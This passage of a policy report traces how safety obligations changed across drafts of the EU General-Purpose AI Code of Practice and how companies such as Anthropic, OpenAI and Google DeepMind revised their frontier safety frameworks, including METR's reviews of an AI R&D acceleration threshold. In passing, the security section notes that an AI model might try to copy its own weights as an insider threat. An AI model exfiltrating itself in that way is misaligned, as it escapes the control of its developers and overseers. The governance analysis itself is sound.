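The Commission could act on them through its October 2026 proposal to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies. Faster drafting would help avoid another postponement of the high-risk duties, but would also leave less time for organisations that already struggle to attend meetings.

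## Comparing drafts: what happened to the safety obligations

Unlike JTC 21's drafts, the three drafts of the Code are public, so anyone can follow a safety obligation from one version to the next. In the second and third drafts, the chairs also explained most of their changes and sometimes named the people who had asked for them.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is an awkward baseline. The chairs described it as "light in detail" and left many questions open, such as who counts as an appropriate outside evaluator. A later version can therefore look stricter because it is more specific, or weaker because it contains exceptions the chairs had not yet considered in November.

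*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added much of the missing detail in December 2024, and the third draft followed in March 2025. The final version came out in July, and its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reduced the safety obligations to ten commitments.

| Obligation | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
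|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the company can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | For every identified risk, unless the model resembles a safe one or no assessor can be found | Much the same |
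| Criteria for acceptable risk | Tiers of severity, one of them intolerable without safeguards | An unacceptable tier for each risk, on a common scale where possible | Measurable tiers for the listed risks, with no common scale | Measurable tiers for the listed risks |
| Security of model weights | Proportionate to the risk | A named security level and a list of measures | The same level "or equivalent", with the measures as examples | A goal that the company defines, covering at least non-state attackers and insiders |
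| Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The same deadlines |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By the release | By the release | By the release, with a short extension in some cases |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | The same, with a summary of EU law | A promise not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture |
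| Public disclosure | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents | Only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Summaries, where necessary |

### External evaluation in four versions

External evaluation, meaning tests by people independent of the provider, changed direction twice.

The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The draft contained no exemptions, but it didn't define "sufficient", so a company could have hired one laboratory for a week and claimed to comply.

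The second draft limited the duty to use outside assessors to companies that couldn't provide enough evidence that their model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. A company that looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own tests and explain why. Companies that did use assessors could disagree with their conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office.

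The chairs kept the duty to arrange outside testing but let companies avoid it if they could justify doing so, and described this as a compromise. They wrote that providers thought there were too few good evaluators, feared that outside testing would become a form of "pre-approval", and considered it potentially unnecessary and onerous. Other participants had strongly urged the chairs to make testing before release mandatory.

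*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now required companies to obtain outside assessments of every systemic risk they had identified, unless the model was derived from a safe model or was "similarly safe" to one. To count as similarly safe, the new model could not score higher than the older one on benchmarks of relevant capabilities, have additional capabilities, or create any new risk scenario that the company could reasonably foresee. On a related exemption, the chairs wrote that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback.

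Suppose a company wants to release a model that scores 60% on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, and the most capable model already on sale scores 55%. The company's safety obligations would differ across the four texts.

| Text | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| First draft | Arrange outside testing, with no indication of how much |
| Second draft | Arrange outside testing, unless it can argue that five extra points add no risk |
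| Third draft | Look for outside assessors for every identified risk, because the higher score rules out the exemption |
| Final text | Much the same as under the third draft |

Under the third draft, the company could skip outside assessment if the model scored 54% and met the other conditions. The older model used for comparison qualified if it had been on the market before 2 May 2025, had no known serious flaws, and was transparent enough for the company to compare them, even if it had never passed an outside test itself.

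The third draft also made the tests more demanding. It gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations and described the qualifications evaluators should have. A company that couldn't find an assessor had to treat the missing assessment as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Under the second draft, it only had to justify the absence.

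Providers won some concessions in the same draft. The duty would start only in November 2025, and companies could turn down assessors who refused to protect confidential information. Under the second draft, outside researchers would have had "non-restrictive access" to models after release. The third draft allowed companies to meet this requirement through an API, which lets researchers send requests to a model without handling its underlying files. But companies also had to provide free credits for non-commercial safety research and access to versions with fewer safeguards.

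The Ada Lovelace Institute found that safeguards had been "considerably diluted" between the first and third drafts, but it welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment.

Nine days after the third draft appeared, the European think tank interface (2025) called mandatory assessment before release "fiercely contested". The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments. Companies also asked the chairs to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. The final text still requires it, with exemptions for similarly safe models and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

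### Reports, publication and whistleblowers

The later drafts weakened the AI Office's chance of seeing a company's evidence before a model was released. The first draft required companies to send their safety reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to". The second gave them until the day of release and only encouraged them to send the reports two weeks earlier. The chairs explained that companies worried an earlier deadline might imply that they needed the AI Office's approval. The third draft dropped the encouragement.

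Another clause in the first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decision. Some respondents called this onerous. The chairs also accepted that it might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research a risk, which would make companies less safe.

That argument is reasonable, but removing the clause made it harder to prove that some omissions are breaches. Suppose a company's internal report describes a test in which the model helped plan a cyberattack, but its report to the AI Office omits the test. The difference between the two reports would have been a breach under the first draft, whereas under the second the AI Office would have to show that the missing test mattered to the company's reasoning.

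The first two drafts required companies to reassess a released model at least every six months. The third draft replaced this fixed interval with updates after a "material change" in the risks, as industry comments on the second draft had requested. The final text restored six-monthly updates for a company's most capable models, with exceptions.

The third draft also required companies to give the AI Office more information during development, although the full report came only with the release. Within four weeks of notifying the Office about a planned model, a company had to describe the risks it had identified, the capabilities it expected and the safety work it planned.

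Public disclosure requirements became weaker at every stage. The first draft had companies publish their safety frameworks and model reports. After providers complained that this was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act, the chairs let them publish model cards instead. These are shorter documents that companies often release anyway. The chairs also presented the right to redact commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had already allowed it in nearly the same words.

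Under the third draft, companies had to publish only where this was "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of systemic risks. A company that publishes nothing can argue that publication was not necessary, whereas under the first draft it would have been in obvious breach. The final text applies a similar condition and requires only summaries.

Whistleblower protection shrank in a different way. The second draft restated companies' main obligations under the EU's whistleblowing directive, including acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Some participants warned that a paraphrase might conflict with the directive, so the chairs moved the summary to a proposed recital. In its place, companies would promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The promise also covered companies with fewer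 than 50 employees, which the second draft had only encouraged to protect whistleblowers.

Removing the summary did not change the directive, which still binds the companies it covers. The later change matters more because the final text lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company could argue that it met the commitment in other ways.

### Numerical targets

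The second draft included dozens of "key performance indicators", many with numerical targets. Under these targets, outside parties would reproduce half of the evaluations behind a company's assessment of its highest risks, and large companies would spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. For the highest risks, a company would spend at least 75% as much engineering time on drawing out a model's full abilities as on its largest non-safety project.

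The chairs labelled most of these indicators "potential" and removed them all in the third draft. They explained repeatedly that companies could game the indicators. A company could, for example, reach the 10% target by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety research. They also thought that counting engineering hours suited some companies badly and would not guarantee good work.

Removing the numerical targets made it harder for the AI Office to show a breach, even if the chairs were right that the targets were poor measures of safety. A company that spends 4% of its research hours on safety has clearly missed a 10% target, but it can more easily claim to have done an "appropriate" amount of exploratory work.

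In one case, the third draft replaced the targets with a demanding standard. It required evaluation results sent to the AI Office to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal. This could improve the tests more than a quota would, but someone at the AI Office would have to judge whether a result was rigorous enough.

### Clauses that became stricter

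Incident reporting became much stricter. The first two drafts required companies to report "without undue delay", repeating the AI Act's wording. The third draft allowed two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity incident or the theft of a model, ten for grave physical harm to a person, and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies also had to send updates every four weeks and keep their records for 36 months instead of 12.

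The chairs reported broad agreement on incident reporting. They could also borrow deadlines from the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead of negotiating new ones. But the provisions on near-misses became weaker. The first draft required companies to report them, the second only encouraged it, and the third covered only those similar to an incident that later happened.

The rules on acceptable risk also improved, though less obviously. Under the first draft, a company that had halted a model could resume work after presenting a cost-benefit analysis. It could conceivably have released a dangerous model because it expected large economic benefits. The second draft required the company to bring the risk below the unacceptable level first.

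But the chairs abandoned a common scale for measuring that level. The second draft called for risk tiers that were comparable across companies where possible. The third dropped this because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently. A company could satisfy the clause by treating a model as unacceptable once it helps a novice produce a known pathogen, and so could a company that waits until the model helps an expert design a new one.

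The drafts both tightened and loosened the security obligations. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The first draft set no particular level of protection for them. The second specified level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 3 means defending against well-resourced attackers other than states. The draft also required companies to take specific measures, including frequent reviews by an accredited outside party.

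In response to complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, the chairs turned these measures into examples in the third draft and let companies choose how to reach the required security level. The change avoids locking companies into outdated techniques, but it also made outside security reviews optional. The chairs also required stronger protection, previously only recommended, where companies foresee more capable attackers. They added AI models themselves to the list of insider threats, since a model might try to copy its own weights.

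The next table marks these changes on the three dimensions of weakening: what a company must do (duty), how easily someone can show a breach (proof), and whether outsiders check the work (check). It omits dimensions that changed little.

| Obligation | First to second draft | Second to third draft | Third draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Duty mixed, proof clearer | Duty weaker | Duty somewhat stronger for unlisted risks |
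| External evaluation | Duty and check weaker, proof clearer | Duty and check stronger, proof clearer | Neutral |
| Acceptable risk | Duty stronger | Duty and proof weaker | Neutral |
| Security | Duty and check stronger, proof clearer | Duty mixed, proof and check weaker | Duty and proof weaker |
| Incidents | Duty weaker on near-misses | Duty stronger, proof clearer | Neutral |
| Reports to the AI Office | Duty, proof and check weaker | Mixed: earlier information, fewer updates | Mixed: regular updates return, extensions allowed |
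| Whistleblowers | Proof clearer | Duty narrower, but covers small companies | Duty and proof weaker |
| Public disclosure | Duty and check weaker | Duty, proof and check weaker | Duty and check weaker |

Another reader might mark several cells differently. Counting cells would also be misleading, because losing an outside check on a dangerous model could matter more than gaining three clearer deadlines.

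### Discrimination and the matching lobby papers

The best-documented case of a change matching a request concerns the risk list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words to make the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to the list of additional risks.

The third draft still required companies to assess a risk on this second list if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and if the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The usual description of the list as "optional" is therefore slightly too strong.

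The second condition is a serious obstacle to assessing discrimination. Suppose thousands of employers use a new model to rank job applicants, and it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. A much weaker model could do the same. The new model's developer could therefore argue that the discrimination doesn't come from the model's advanced capabilities, and leave it out of the assessment.

The matching wording does not show why the chairs moved the risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the chairs may have concluded on their own that discrimination fit the definition poorly. The AI Office had also noted in the second draft that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, so the list was already under review when participants sent their comments.

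The legal argument is not decisive either, because the same definition covers effects on fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination, and risks that are significant because of a model's reach. The chairs could have kept discrimination on the main list on that basis. The companies' request probably made the change more likely, but nobody outside the drafting group can tell whether the change would have happened without it.

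The final text still leaves discrimination off the list of four risks, but it requires companies to compile a wider list of possible systemic risks, using categories that include fundamental rights, before deciding which ones apply. A company that ignores discrimination therefore has more to explain than under the third draft.

### Did the drafts go beyond the AI Act?

Some legal scholars thought the third draft went beyond the Act. A code is supposed to explain how companies can meet their obligations, and in these scholars' view the chairs had no authority to add new ones. If they were right, some of the cuts simply returned the text to what legislators had agreed.

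The argument is stronger for some clauses than for others. Article 55 contains no duty to publish safety reports, and the chairs said they limited publication in the third draft to align the code with the Act. They also deleted a requirement to record the number of business users because it was not in the Act.

The law is less clear on external evaluation. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who should do it. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to internal or external testing, as appropriate. Companies read this as leaving the choice to them, while the chairs read it as allowing the Code to set out when external testing is appropriate. The chairs' reading is plausible, since a company assessing its own most dangerous model has a conflict of interest.

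Defenders of a more demanding text could also point out that nobody has to follow it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute republished, the chairs described the chapter as "a way of complying" with the Act. This only partly answers the objection, because proving compliance another way takes more effort and brings less certainty.

The legal explanation fits much of the pattern. Later drafts made incident reporting stricter, which the Act explicitly requires, and weakened publication, which it does not explicitly require. The main exception is external evaluation, which survived despite having a weak basis in the Act's text.

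Under Carpenter and Moss's test, cutting a requirement that legislators never intended would not be capture, even if companies had lobbied for the cut. It still counts as weakening in this report, because the public learns less or a company does less. A cut can be both legally correct and bad for safety.

The legal argument and lobbying are also hard to separate. A company that wants to avoid publishing its reports will naturally say that the law doesn't require publication. The chairs may accept the argument because it is right, because they want the company's signature, or for both reasons.

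### Pressure during the final months

Several of the most visible attempts to influence the Code came too late to explain the early changes. Meta's threat not to sign came after the second draft, so it can't explain the concessions in that draft. The US Mission to the EU sent its letter opposing the Code in April 2025, after the third draft. The closed talks with American companies that Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati described in Tech Policy Press in June could have influenced only the final version.

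Before the final code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati warned that American providers were using privileged access to weaken the text. Comparing the third draft from March with the final code from July supports them on some clauses. The provisions on security, whistleblower protection and publication all became weaker.

On other clauses, the companies got only some of what they wanted, or none of it. External evaluation stayed compulsory, the incident deadlines remained, and six-monthly updates returned. The companies may have blocked stricter clauses that the chairs were considering in the spring, but no public draft from those months exists to test this. In the third draft, the chairs still expected to write a fourth.

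The US letter's influence is even harder to trace because it opposed the Code generally, so researchers can't match it to a particular clause as they can with the Google and Microsoft papers. The Commission published the Code and invited companies to sign it, so the letter failed in its main aim. It may have made officials more anxious to satisfy American providers, but pressure from the companies, legal doubts or a wish to finish could equally explain a softer clause in July.

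Meta's threat seems to have worked poorly for Meta, which got a shorter text but still refused to sign. It may have helped other companies more, since any clause the chairs softened to keep Meta was softer for them too.

### Copyright as a comparison

One insider thought that companies pressed harder on copyright than on safety, and the drafts are consistent with this. In the first draft, a company that also ran a search engine had to ensure that websites that opted out of AI crawling did not become harder to find. By the third, it was only encouraged to do so. The second draft required companies to make reasonable efforts to assess whether datasets from other companies complied with copyright. In the third, they had to ask only whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, and did not have to verify individual works.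 The duty to obey robots.txt remained. Some safety obligations also became weaker, but the copyright chapter gained nothing comparable to the new incident deadlines.

### How much of the change came from companies

The chairs' explanations are the best evidence of why the obligations changed. In the safety part of the second draft, they cited feedback from providers on four points: external evaluation, the timing of reports to the AI Office, publication, and the estimation of computing power. In the third draft, they mentioned providers once, as particularly worried about the paperwork from repeated assessments. Elsewhere they usually referred to "stakeholders" or "respondents" without specifying which groups they meant.

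Three of the four points in the second draft concern who sees or checks a company's work. This fits the prediction that companies would seek changes to verification more than to the main duties. Companies did not need to argue against assessing the risk of biological weapons, but they had much to gain from deciding who would see the results and when.

| Change | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
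|---|---|---|
| Narrower external evaluation in the second draft | Providers, with other groups pulling the opposite way | Strong: the chairs said so |
| Later reports to the AI Office | Providers | Strong: the chairs said so |
| Less publication | Providers at first, then also doubts about the Act | Strong for the second draft, moderate for the third |
| Fewer routine assessments in the third draft | Many participants, especially providers | Strong: the chairs said so |
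| Discrimination moved to the second list | Google and Microsoft, the definition in the Act, or both | Moderate |
| Numerical targets removed | The chairs' worry about gaming, possibly with industry complaints | Weak |
| Incident deadlines added | Broad agreement and a model in the Act | Strong |
| Changes between March and July | Companies, the US government, legal doubts or simplification | Weak |

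Even the strong entries depend on the chairs' honesty and memory. The chairs had a reason to present their changes as balanced responses to feedback, and participants who raised a point in a private workshop may have influenced them without being mentioned in the explanation. But the chairs had little reason to invent pressure from providers, since admitting it exposed them to criticism.

Providers were therefore responsible for several of the cuts to outside checks, particularly in the second draft. But they did not control the text. The chairs tightened the external evaluation requirement in March and kept it compulsory in July despite continued opposition. The chairs' independence may explain those decisions, though they also gave way on publication and the timing of reports, as the signing game predicts.

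## Audits of company promises: frontier safety commitments

A company can usually rewrite its own frontier safety commitments without anyone else's agreement, whereas companies that wanted to soften a clause in the Code had to persuade its independent authors.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 the Biden administration negotiated eight voluntary commitments with seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. Officials helped write the text but had no law they could use if a company refused. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market.

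The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing good practice. Within days Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has since published guidance on what a safety framework should contain. Through the forum, companies that had promised to follow good practice also help define it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at Seoul in 2024, were stronger on paper. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate.

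People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called voluntary commitments a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and gave policymakers prototypes. According to the article, no binding American rule required companies to keep their commitments.

### The Paris Call

Governments were still collecting promises of this kind in November 2026. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories that day. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

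The list of signatories and the text were still changing. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to the Canadian copy's list of subjects on which the signatories want immediate results.

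Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same clause limits that support to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could therefore sign, change nothing, and argue that it had kept its promise.

Another, stricter paragraph commits all the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, backed by independent evaluation. But in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any such standards, developers have nothing to comply with. The firmest promise is to build shutdown mechanisms for all model operations within the developers' control, including training and internal use.

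Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments. Softer wording on outside testing was evidently not enough to persuade them to sign.

### What the audits measure

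The most systematic audit of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% in the preprint and 54% in the conference version.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged roughly 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found poor security. Companies have good reason to keep security details from thieves, but customers and regulators can't rely on a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

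The study also has no comparison group. OpenAI might have published the same documents without the White House's encouragement, in which case its 83% score is little evidence that the commitments had an effect. To test the prediction that signatories of a code without checks behave no better than other companies, researchers would need scores for similar companies that did not sign, or scores from before July 2023.

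The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, tries to measure more of what companies do. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The index covers conduct such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models, but much of the evidence still came from the companies, and the grades depend on how strict the graders are.

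Other audits cover only the frameworks themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found many shared elements, such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. This kind of comparison shows that an element is present, but not that the company's threshold is sensible or that anyone would act on it.

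Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve frameworks more severely in late 2025. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set numerical limits for acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make the company pause development. Those omissions are serious because the Seoul commitments depend on thresholds and on companies' willingness to stop.

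A low score for written commitments doesn't prove dangerous conduct, and a company could raise its score by improving the text alone. But the omissions are the kind that theory predicts when industry writes the rules. The companies covered biological weapons and cyberattacks but left out the numbers an outsider would need to tell whether a limit had been passed.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

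Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the longest public history. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the same version, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand, about a week before it applied that level to Claude Opus 4. The exclusion may have been realistic, since a determined employee with the right access is very hard to stop, but few regulated companies can amend a rule the week before it starts to apply to them.

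Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, changed much more. It dropped Anthropic's pledge to halt training once a model crossed a set threshold if the company could not be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping the promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is reasonable and follows from the free-riding problem, but it applies just as well to almost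 any burdensome safeguard, and every competitor can make it about the others.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the exchange more fully. Anthropic recast some safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations", including RAND's security level 4, one step above the level in the second draft of the Code, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. It added regular reports on the overall danger from its models and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the new version to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

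People who had followed the policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change explicitly written in a personal capacity, pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic replied on LessWrong, an online forum, that staff had never described the policy that way, and that moving from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one was a massive change. Both can be right, because a clause in the small print can give a company the right to withdraw a promise that most readers took to be firm. This is one reason audits of headline commitments can mislead.

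OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made parts of their frameworks depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

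| Company and period | Looser | Stricter | Link to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | No pledge to pause; some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry | Regular risk reports and a procedure for outside review | Will match better safeguards if the cost is similar |
| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | Persuasion no longer among the main tracked risks | AI self-improvement became a tracked risk of its own | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
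| Google DeepMind, 2024 to September 2025 | Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry | New threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews for some large-scale internal uses | Adoption may depend on whether others follow |

All three companies mostly expanded their disclosure and their lists of risks, but they made their promises to stop or to spend heavily conditional. None of them needed anyone's permission to make these changes. If these clauses had been in the Code, the companies would have had to persuade the chairs to change them, in at least one public round of comments.

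Anthropic's conditional promise to match competitors can only raise its safeguards, though the company decides whether a rival's safeguard is better and what it would cost. OpenAI's conditional clause can only lower that company's safeguards. If every company adopted a clause like OpenAI's and one developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, all the others would gain a reason to relax theirs just as the danger had increased.

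### Anthropic and its own threshold

The best-documented test of a company judging itself concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic wants to know when its models are speeding up the development of their successors, because dangerous capabilities could then arrive faster than it can prepare for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report, so Anthropic revised the rule shortly before it had to apply it.

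*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

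The choice of measure matters a great deal because staff productivity can rise much faster than overall progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which would have been well above a threshold of doubled staff productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress might take a tenfold increase in what researchers get done, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and did not take part in its investigation.

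Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

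METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress in a year and about six days. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

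Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it left out what a reader most needed to know. The Code's drafters had removed a clause that could catch this kind of omission by requiring companies to give the AI Office the same report they used internally.

No available measurement could have distinguished a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03. METR's main analysis for October put the pace at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of baseline is also debatable. METR compared the latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the increase look too large. The policy also directs Anthropic to consider the fastest sustained period before AI helped much. In an invented example,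 if models now gain 19 points a year and gained 10 in METR's baseline period, the factor is 1.9. If they gained 12 points a year in the fastest period, the factor is only 1.6.

The cause of the increase also matters. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October. At a pace of 1.9, AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. That easily counts as "a substantial part", but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

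Under this much uncertainty, a company judging itself can reach a convenient answer without lying, by choosing one reasonable baseline over another. A regulator would have the same freedom, but it would not lose money by finding that the threshold had been met.

Anthropic publicly changed its position over two weeks in the filings for its planned share sale. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be candid, separate from its safety policy. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. It said it had reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations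 for future models, not from the performance of its current ones.

Three days before METR published, Anthropic had said that the change was close, so the publication may not have prompted it. METR had been examining Anthropic's data since August and may have influenced the company earlier, or both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same figures.

The declaration is evidence against the simple theory that companies judge themselves in their own favour. Anthropic could have waited for more data, but instead used the broader of the two tests in its policy. Waiting would have been bad for safety, since benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. However, Anthropic gave up little by making the declaration, because version 3.0 had removed the pledge to pause and nothing in the current policy forces the company to stop training once it meets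 this threshold.

Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for security threats from people and from AI systems, and systematically test whether its models behave as intended. The more demanding measures remain recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. If a company faces few consequences for admitting that a threshold has been crossed, it may be more honest in its admissions, but each admission also becomes less useful to the public.

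Outsiders cannot check the forecast on which the declaration depends. In its filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to Zinner, this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation may well be sincere, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the threshold. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without publishing it.

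METR's access has nevertheless improved. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. In the November investigation, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, and could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

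These reviews come closest to an audit of conduct, but they exist because Anthropic agreed to them, so they provide no evidence about companies that have never invited outside reviewers. A company that lets evaluators find its mistakes can also get worse publicity than one that keeps its reports private. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, saw the August report as a moderately positive sign despite its alarming parts, because Anthropic had disclosed much that it did not have to.

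### California and New York

Two American states have turned company-written frameworks into legal duties. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both laws, so companies influenced the laws by writing the frameworks as well as by lobbying.

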